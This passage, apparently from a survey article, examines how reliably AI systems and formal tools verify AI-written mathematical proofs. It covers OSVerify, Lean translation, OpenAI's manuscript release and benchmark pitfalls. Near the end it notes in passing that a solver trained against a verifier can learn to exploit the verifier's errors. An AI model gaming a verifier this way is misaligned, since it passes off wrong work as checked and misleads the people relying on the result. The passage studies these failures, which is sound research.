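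Their system, OSVerify, looks for errors and confirms them in separate steps. A proposer divides the proof into halves and then quarters, much like the pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues, and looks for errors in the whole and in every part. It always has the full proof available, so it is less likely to object to a step whose justification appears elsewhere. A validator then judges each suspected error 16 times as imaginary, minor or substantial. The share of "substantial" verdicts on the most serious suspected error becomes the proof's score, and OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold. The pessimistic method, by contrast, can reject a proof without a validator confirming the objection.

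The team had reference answers for the training problems, so they could train the validator further. For wrong solutions, a model with the reference answer, and sometimes a grading guide, judged each suspected error five times. The error counted as real if at least three of the five verdicts confirmed it. For correct solutions, every suspected error counted as false. The validator learned to reproduce these labels without seeing the reference. The GSM8K recipe uses the same idea, but for whole gradings instead of individual suspected errors.

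The next table gives the share of wrong solutions that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones. Every method used GPT-OSS-120B, which the team chose because it was weak enough that the problems were hard for it.

| | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | First Proof problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and correct solutions | 58 and 50 | 163 and 37 | 59 and 35 |
| Voting over 16 checks | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
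| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify, trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

On average, experts had 46% fewer wrong solutions to read with OSVerify than with voting, and 57% fewer when OSVerify used the trained validator. On the First Proof problems, OSVerify also did better than voting at every token budget tested, so the gain there doesn't come only from more computation.

The exact percentages are uncertain. With 35 correct solutions, a 5% limit allows only one false rejection, so one or two unusual proofs can determine the threshold. The team also chose each threshold using the test solutions themselves. A mathematician with unread proofs would need a separate set of proofs known to be correct, from similar problems, to set a threshold.

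Another problem with the Putnam set is that a verifier could separate correct from wrong solutions partly by style, because the correct ones are official and the wrong ones come from language models. The validator, which was trained on a similar set, gained by far the most there. It gained nothing on Hard2Verify, where models wrote both the correct and the wrong solutions, though Nie and colleagues attribute that to the proposer, which had missed the remaining errors. The First Proof figures are probably the best guide to research use.

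OSVerify has also found errors in new research. One was in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of review by other AI systems found nothing wrong with the draft, but OSVerify found a mistake, which its authors then fixed. This account comes from Liu, who helped to write both the draft and OSVerify. The demonstration is impressive, but such successes don't show how many false objections a user would have to read.

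### What a formal proof settles

Lean avoids most of these problems. A formal proof spells out every step in a language with fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. If the proof passes, the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms. The check requires no votes or threshold, and its result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof.

But somebody has to translate the theorem into Lean, and the kernel doesn't check whether the translation is faithful. Suppose a theorem concerns networks with a certain property, and a mistake in the translated definition makes the property impossible for any network to satisfy. Lean will then accept any claim about such networks, because no counterexample can exist. A person or a language model has to compare the formal statement with the original, although this requires far less reading than checking a full proof.

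Yang and colleagues tried to translate their 398 theorem statements into Lean. Each translation had to compile and pass two checks by both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For the first check, a model that had not seen the original turned the Lean statement back into English, and the reviewers compared the result with the original. For the second, they looked for statements that were trivially true. Only 221 translations (55.5%) passed, and the team calls even these provisional. Proving the statements in Lean would be a further and usually much larger task.

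A mismatch between the formal statement and the informal claim is also a risk outside benchmarks. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that includes an outside force. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean, but according to Liu, critics still disputed whether the formal statement captured the informal claim.

### The 722 manuscripts

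On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Most of these problems have no reference solution, so the release is a realistic test of the methods above.

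OpenAI's earlier release, in August, had ten results, all with Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in the newer release have a Lean proof, according to the repository. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and warns that results without a Lean proof may contain errors.

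The first errors appeared within a day. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a wrong sign invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, and OpenAI withdrew all three. It revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting statements. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the sign error, whereas Infobae credits outside experts. If an internal audit can find such errors, OpenAI could have run one before publication.

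In late November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that is not an estimate of the error rate, since few people have read most of the others closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable, and some proofs to contain errors that may be serious. He is concerned about the results without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and one of those had a Lean proof.

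Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints, which Liu lists under the October release, and found mathematical mistakes in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had missed. Yet the main conclusions of all 11 held up after revision. These proofs would probably score 0.5 on DeepSeek's scale, but a verifier that can only accept or reject would have had to either discard 11 apparently sound results or let their mistakes into the literature.

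## Measuring how far a verifier's verdicts can be trusted

Published error rates come from solutions that people have already graded, many of which are usually correct. Attempts at an open problem may include very few correct solutions, or none. A verifier with the same error rates is much less trustworthy on these attempts, because most of the ones it accepts may be wrong.

### When correct solutions are rare

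Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions and 10% of flawed ones. If 20 out of 1,000 solutions are correct, it accepts 19 correct solutions and 98 flawed ones, so only 16% of the solutions it accepts are correct. This fraction is the verifier's precision, $\tau p/s$ in Iyengar's formula, and it depends on $p$, the share of all solutions that are correct. Only $p$ varies in the table.

| Correct solutions | Verifier's accuracy | Verifier's precision | Accuracy of rejecting everything |
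|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 92.5% | 90% | 50% |
| 1 in 5 | 91.0% | 70% | 80% |
| 1 in 20 | 90.3% | 33% | 95% |
| 1 in 50 | 90.1% | 16% | 98% |

Accuracy barely changes from row to row, but precision falls sharply. In the last row, rejecting every solution would be more accurate than using the verifier. To reach 90% precision there, the verifier could wrongly accept only about 0.2% of flawed solutions.

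This is why Nie and colleagues compare verifiers at a fixed limit on the share of correct solutions rejected, instead of by accuracy. At their 5% limit, a single yes-or-no verdict from GPT-OSS-120B scored zero on two of their three test sets. It rejected more than 5% of the correct solutions, and because a single verdict has no threshold to adjust, the only way to meet the limit was to accept everything.

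*GTBench* (2026), a graph theory benchmark, shows that how far a judge's verdicts can be trusted depends on which model wrote the solutions. A model judge passed 82% of GPT-5's solutions, and human graders passed 81%. For Llama 3.3 70B, a much weaker solver, the judge passed 9% and the human graders passed none, so every solution the judge accepted was wrong. The judge's percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests a very small set of problems.

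Generating more attempts makes a false acceptance more likely. If a verifier accepts each flawed solution 2% of the time, it will accept at least one of 100 flawed solutions with probability $1-0.98^{100}$, or 87%. A solver that can't solve a problem will then usually end up with an accepted solution anyway. This calculation assumes that the verifier errs independently on different solutions. If the attempts all repeat one mistake, the verifier may accept nearly all of them or none. Across many problems, the average is still two false acceptances per 100 flawed solutions, but they are concentrated on fewer problems.

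### Graded proofs and the people who graded them

To estimate these error rates for proofs, researchers need many proofs with reliable grades. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges, who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked 43% of the proofs correct and the rest incorrect.

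Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed 90.4% of the time. This figure measures agreement between the judges, though it is often treated as the accuracy of the human labels. If each judge errs independently with probability $e$, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$, so 90.4% agreement implies an error rate of about 5% per judge. A perfect verifier would then match a single judge's label about 95% of the time.

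GPT-5 matched the labels on 89.3% of 292 test proofs with one judgement and 90.8% with a majority vote of five. By this measure, it did about as well as a second human judge. Mahdavi and colleagues treat 90.4% as the ceiling and conclude that the test can't distinguish strong verifiers, since GPT-OSS-120B already scores 87.7%. A ceiling of 95% would leave more room to distinguish them than the paper suggests, though with 292 proofs, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way.

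The 5% estimate may also be too low. Dekoninck's team found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and both judges can miss an error that is easy to overlook. Huang's team found cases like this when they reread proofs that GPT-5 had rejected and human graders had passed, so some of a strong verifier's apparent mistakes are mistakes in the labels.

Mahdavi and colleagues used six sets, which include the corpus and other material, and warn against drawing conclusions from any one test.

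| Set | Contents | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Recent olympiads | 204 proofs from three 2025 competitions | accept or reject |
| ProofBench | 429 proofs, correct if they earn 6 or 7 points | accept or reject |
| Open Proof Corpus | 292 test proofs, plus about 3,000 for training | accept or reject |
| Challenge-19 | solutions to 19 hard problems with final answers | accept or reject |
| Corpus selection set | 60 problems with 8 proofs each | pick the best |
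| ProofBench selection set | 29 problems with 16 proofs each | pick the best |

The olympiad set probably has the most reliable labels, because most of its proofs were either graded by at least two people or officially accepted by the competition. But fewer than one in six of its proofs are correct, and one model family, Gemini, wrote most of the correct ones.

### High scores without any mathematics

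A verifier can score well on an unbalanced test by recognizing the topic or the author. Mahdavi's team demonstrated this on the Open Proof Corpus with a small classifier. A 0.6-billion-parameter model turned each problem and proof into an embedding (a list of numbers summarizing the text), and a two-layer network predicted the label from it. The classifier was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.

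They also wrote a rule that involves no learning. It answers "correct" if the text contains a row of three hyphens and doesn't contain the word "triangle", and "incorrect" otherwise. The rule scored 65.1%, above Qwen3-8B at 64.4% and GPT-4.1 at 61.4%. It works because language models often get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with hyphens.

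Only 36% of the test proofs are correct, so answering "incorrect" every time would score about 64%. The rule gets only about three more proofs right than that, so its score is less impressive than it looks. Its win over the two language models mostly shows that they were no better than a constant answer. The classifier is more worrying because it scored 11 points above the constant answer without checking any steps.

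Neither result proves that larger verifiers rely on such cues. To test this, Mahdavi and colleagues built Challenge-19 with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem. A verifier that judges a solution by its topic or by the model that wrote it can do no better than chance on Challenge-19.

### What the prompt asks for

The same model can look lenient or strict depending on its prompt. Mahdavi's team compared three prompts on the recent olympiad proofs, taking the majority of five judgements each time. The first is a general prompt for checking solutions, the second comes from the Open Proof Corpus, and the third tells the model to accept a proof only if every step is rigorously justified.

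| Prompt | Qwen3-30B precision | Qwen3-30B recall | GPT-OSS-120B precision | GPT-OSS-120B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18.3% | 99.9% | 41.8% | 95.5% |
| Open Proof Corpus | 22.9% | 100.0% | 46.3% | 99.2% |
| Strict | 57.6% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 45.1% |

With the general prompt, Qwen accepted nearly everything, so its precision was close to the share of correct proofs in the set. The strict prompt greatly improved its precision. With the strict prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's acceptances were trustworthy, but it rejected more than half of the correct proofs.

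Part of this difference comes from different standards of correctness. The Open Proof Corpus prompt sets the passing score at 5 of 7 points, whereas the strict prompt makes any gap in the argument grounds for rejection. A proof with a small, fixable omission should therefore pass under the first prompt and fail under the second. A verifier's precision and recall are hard to interpret without knowing the prompt and the grading standard behind the labels.

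Newer models are sensitive to prompts too. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models on olympiad proofs. The models' balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected) ranged from 76.6% to 87.7% when averaged over three prompts. The strict prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by as much as 27.3 percentage points, mainly by making the model reject correct proofs.

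Naik's team also looked at how verifiers miss errors. Sometimes a verifier repeats the flawed argument and approves it, and sometimes it supplies a missing argument without mentioning the gap. One of the team's prompts uses the second behavior by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if it needed repairs. The team combined 12 calls using eight different prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight of the calls accepted it. On ProofBench, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, from 75.5% to 85.2%. Prompts that look for different faults probably share fewer errors than repeated runs of one prompt. However, the team needed graded proofs to find a good combination, and those are scarce for research mathematics.

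### What reinforcement learning changed

Mahdavi and colleagues used the Open Proof Corpus to train Qwen3-30B to match human verdicts, through the reinforcement learning described earlier. With the corpus prompt, training raised precision on the recent olympiad proofs from 22.9% to 54.0% and lowered recall only from 100% to 94.6%. It also removed most of the difference between prompts.

On Challenge-19, precision went from 60.4% to 62.6% after training, a change within the margin of error, while recall fell from 67% to 17%. For every 100 correct and 100 incorrect solutions, the untrained verifier accepted 67 correct and 44 incorrect ones, and the trained verifier accepted 17 correct and 10 incorrect ones. Training made the verifier accept far fewer solutions, but those it accepted were about as likely to be wrong as before.

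The team thinks training mainly taught the model to spot an inadequate style of proof, such as one with missing justifications, and to set a better threshold for acceptance. They think it did little to improve the model's grasp of the mathematics. Their results with the strict prompt support this, because using that prompt without any training had nearly the same effect as training on both sets. The prompt gave 57.6% precision and 87.1% recall on the olympiad proofs, and 64.9% precision and 15.5% recall on Challenge-19.

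Another explanation is that the two tests call for different abilities. A missing justification is a real defect in a proof, so a verifier should notice it. Challenge-19 consists of problems that GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, solves less than 70% of the time. Qwen may be unable to find the errors in those solutions, even if it has learned to check well, because it can't work out the right answers itself. The drop in recall may also be partly justified, since a solution can reach the right answer by a bad argument. Dekoninck and colleagues found that o3's score fell by almost 30% when solutions needed a valid proof as well as the right answer.

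Even if this second explanation is right, 37% of the acceptances were still wrong. Testing the trained verifier on final-answer problems that it can solve would help distinguish the two explanations. If precision rose on those problems, training would have improved its checking within the limits of its mathematical ability.

Later work suggests that training can do more than make a verifier stricter. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge university-level proofs and tested it on 94 proofs it had not seen in training.

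| Training, each row adding to or changing the one above | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the right verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the right verdict and analysis | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More expert-graded proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Repaired, correct proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% |

Rewarding only the verdict made the verifier stricter, as it had for Qwen. In the last step, the team had models repair flawed proofs using experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as correct examples. The verifier then did better than the untrained model on both measures. With so few test proofs, a difference of a few points means little, and nobody has tested this verifier on a balanced set like Challenge-19.

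### GPT-5 on two olympiad problems

When Mahdavi's team tried to automate grading, GPT-5 accepted seven of 48 flawed proofs. GPT-OSS had written the proofs, 24 for each of two hard problems from the 2025 US olympiad. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote fixed the problem.

The paper gives GPT-5's accuracy as 87.2%, but 41 out of 48 is 85.4%. Both figures are only a few points below its score on the Open Proof Corpus, where a large minority of the proofs are correct. None of the proofs in this test were correct, so GPT-5's precision was zero.

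Selection probably made these proofs harder to judge. They came from different methods of using extra computation, some of which generate many proofs and keep the one a model rates highest, so the flawed proofs that survive tend to be convincing. GPT-5, the stronger of the two models, still accepted about 15% of the flawed proofs, but the test covers only two problems, so that rate is a rough estimate.

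In many of the systems described earlier, a model checks its own solutions, which may be even harder than checking another model's. Dekoninck and colleagues had four models judge their own and one another's proofs, and three of the four were least accurate when judging their own. o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs and 85% to 88% of those by the other three models.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a more extreme case. When a model checked its own answers to OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, its rejections were nearly always right, but it rejected only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers. Acceptance by such a verifier is almost no evidence that an answer is correct, and training a model on this signal would reward many wrong answers. More generally, a solver trained against a verifier can learn to exploit the verifier's errors.

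### Models from 2026

For the broadest comparison of recent models, Kong and colleagues had experts grade 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. The last column counts a rejection only if the verifier's explanation also agreed well enough with the experts' analysis, as judged by another model.

| Verifier | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected for a sound reason |
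|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

At these rates, if one proof in 50 were correct, precision (the share of accepted proofs that are correct) would be about 6% for GPT-5.5 and 3% for Claude Opus 4.8. These estimates are too low for ordinary use, because the team deliberately kept proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts had differed. The figures describe how verifiers handle plausible, difficult proofs, which also tend to survive selection.

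GPT-5.5 caught the most flawed proofs partly because it was strict. It rejected 95 correct proofs, 94 of them for trivial reasons, for example because they left out something that mathematicians conventionally omit. On 31 doctoral-level problems, the models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more flawed ones (a rank correlation of 0.78), but proof-writing skill correlated only weakly (0.21) with overall judgement, as measured by a score that also counts wrongly rejected proofs.

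In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in 48 solutions to the 2025 US olympiad and asked 20 models to grade them from 0 to 7. No model agreed with the experts' grades as closely as two experts agreed with each other. Giving partial marks for planted errors is harder than the yes-or-no grading on which GPT-5 reached human level in the Open Proof Corpus, so the two results need not conflict. Even the experts gave identical marks only 58% of the time, though they were within a point of each other 85% of the time.

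Without expert grades, the choice of verifier can determine the result. In *LemmaBench* (2026), three models judged Gemini 3 Pro's attempts to prove 358 lemmas from research papers. GPT-5 accepted 12 (3%), Gemini 3 Pro accepted 57 (16%), and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 104 (29%). The verdicts alone don't show which success rate is closest to the truth. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds that the best cheap open models agree with human pass-or-fail grades as well as frontier models do, but it does not name a best judge because the ranking changed between samples and benchmarks.

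Tests on research proofs are very small. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used 11 valid and 10 invalid proofs. GPT-5.4, asked to judge whole proofs, repeatedly accepted some of the invalid ones and rejected some of the valid ones over unstated but standard conventions. The paper's system, which checks steps and then confirms any suspected flaw, found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. With only 10 invalid proofs, a system that misses a quarter of such flaws would still find all 10 about 6% of the time.

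Evidence on the newest models comes mostly from individual cases. In one case described by Liu, GPT-6 Pro drafted a manuscript on a conjecture from representation theory, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated the proof. Several clean reviews by closely related models are therefore weak evidence that a research proof is correct, especially after a model has revised it in response to earlier objections.
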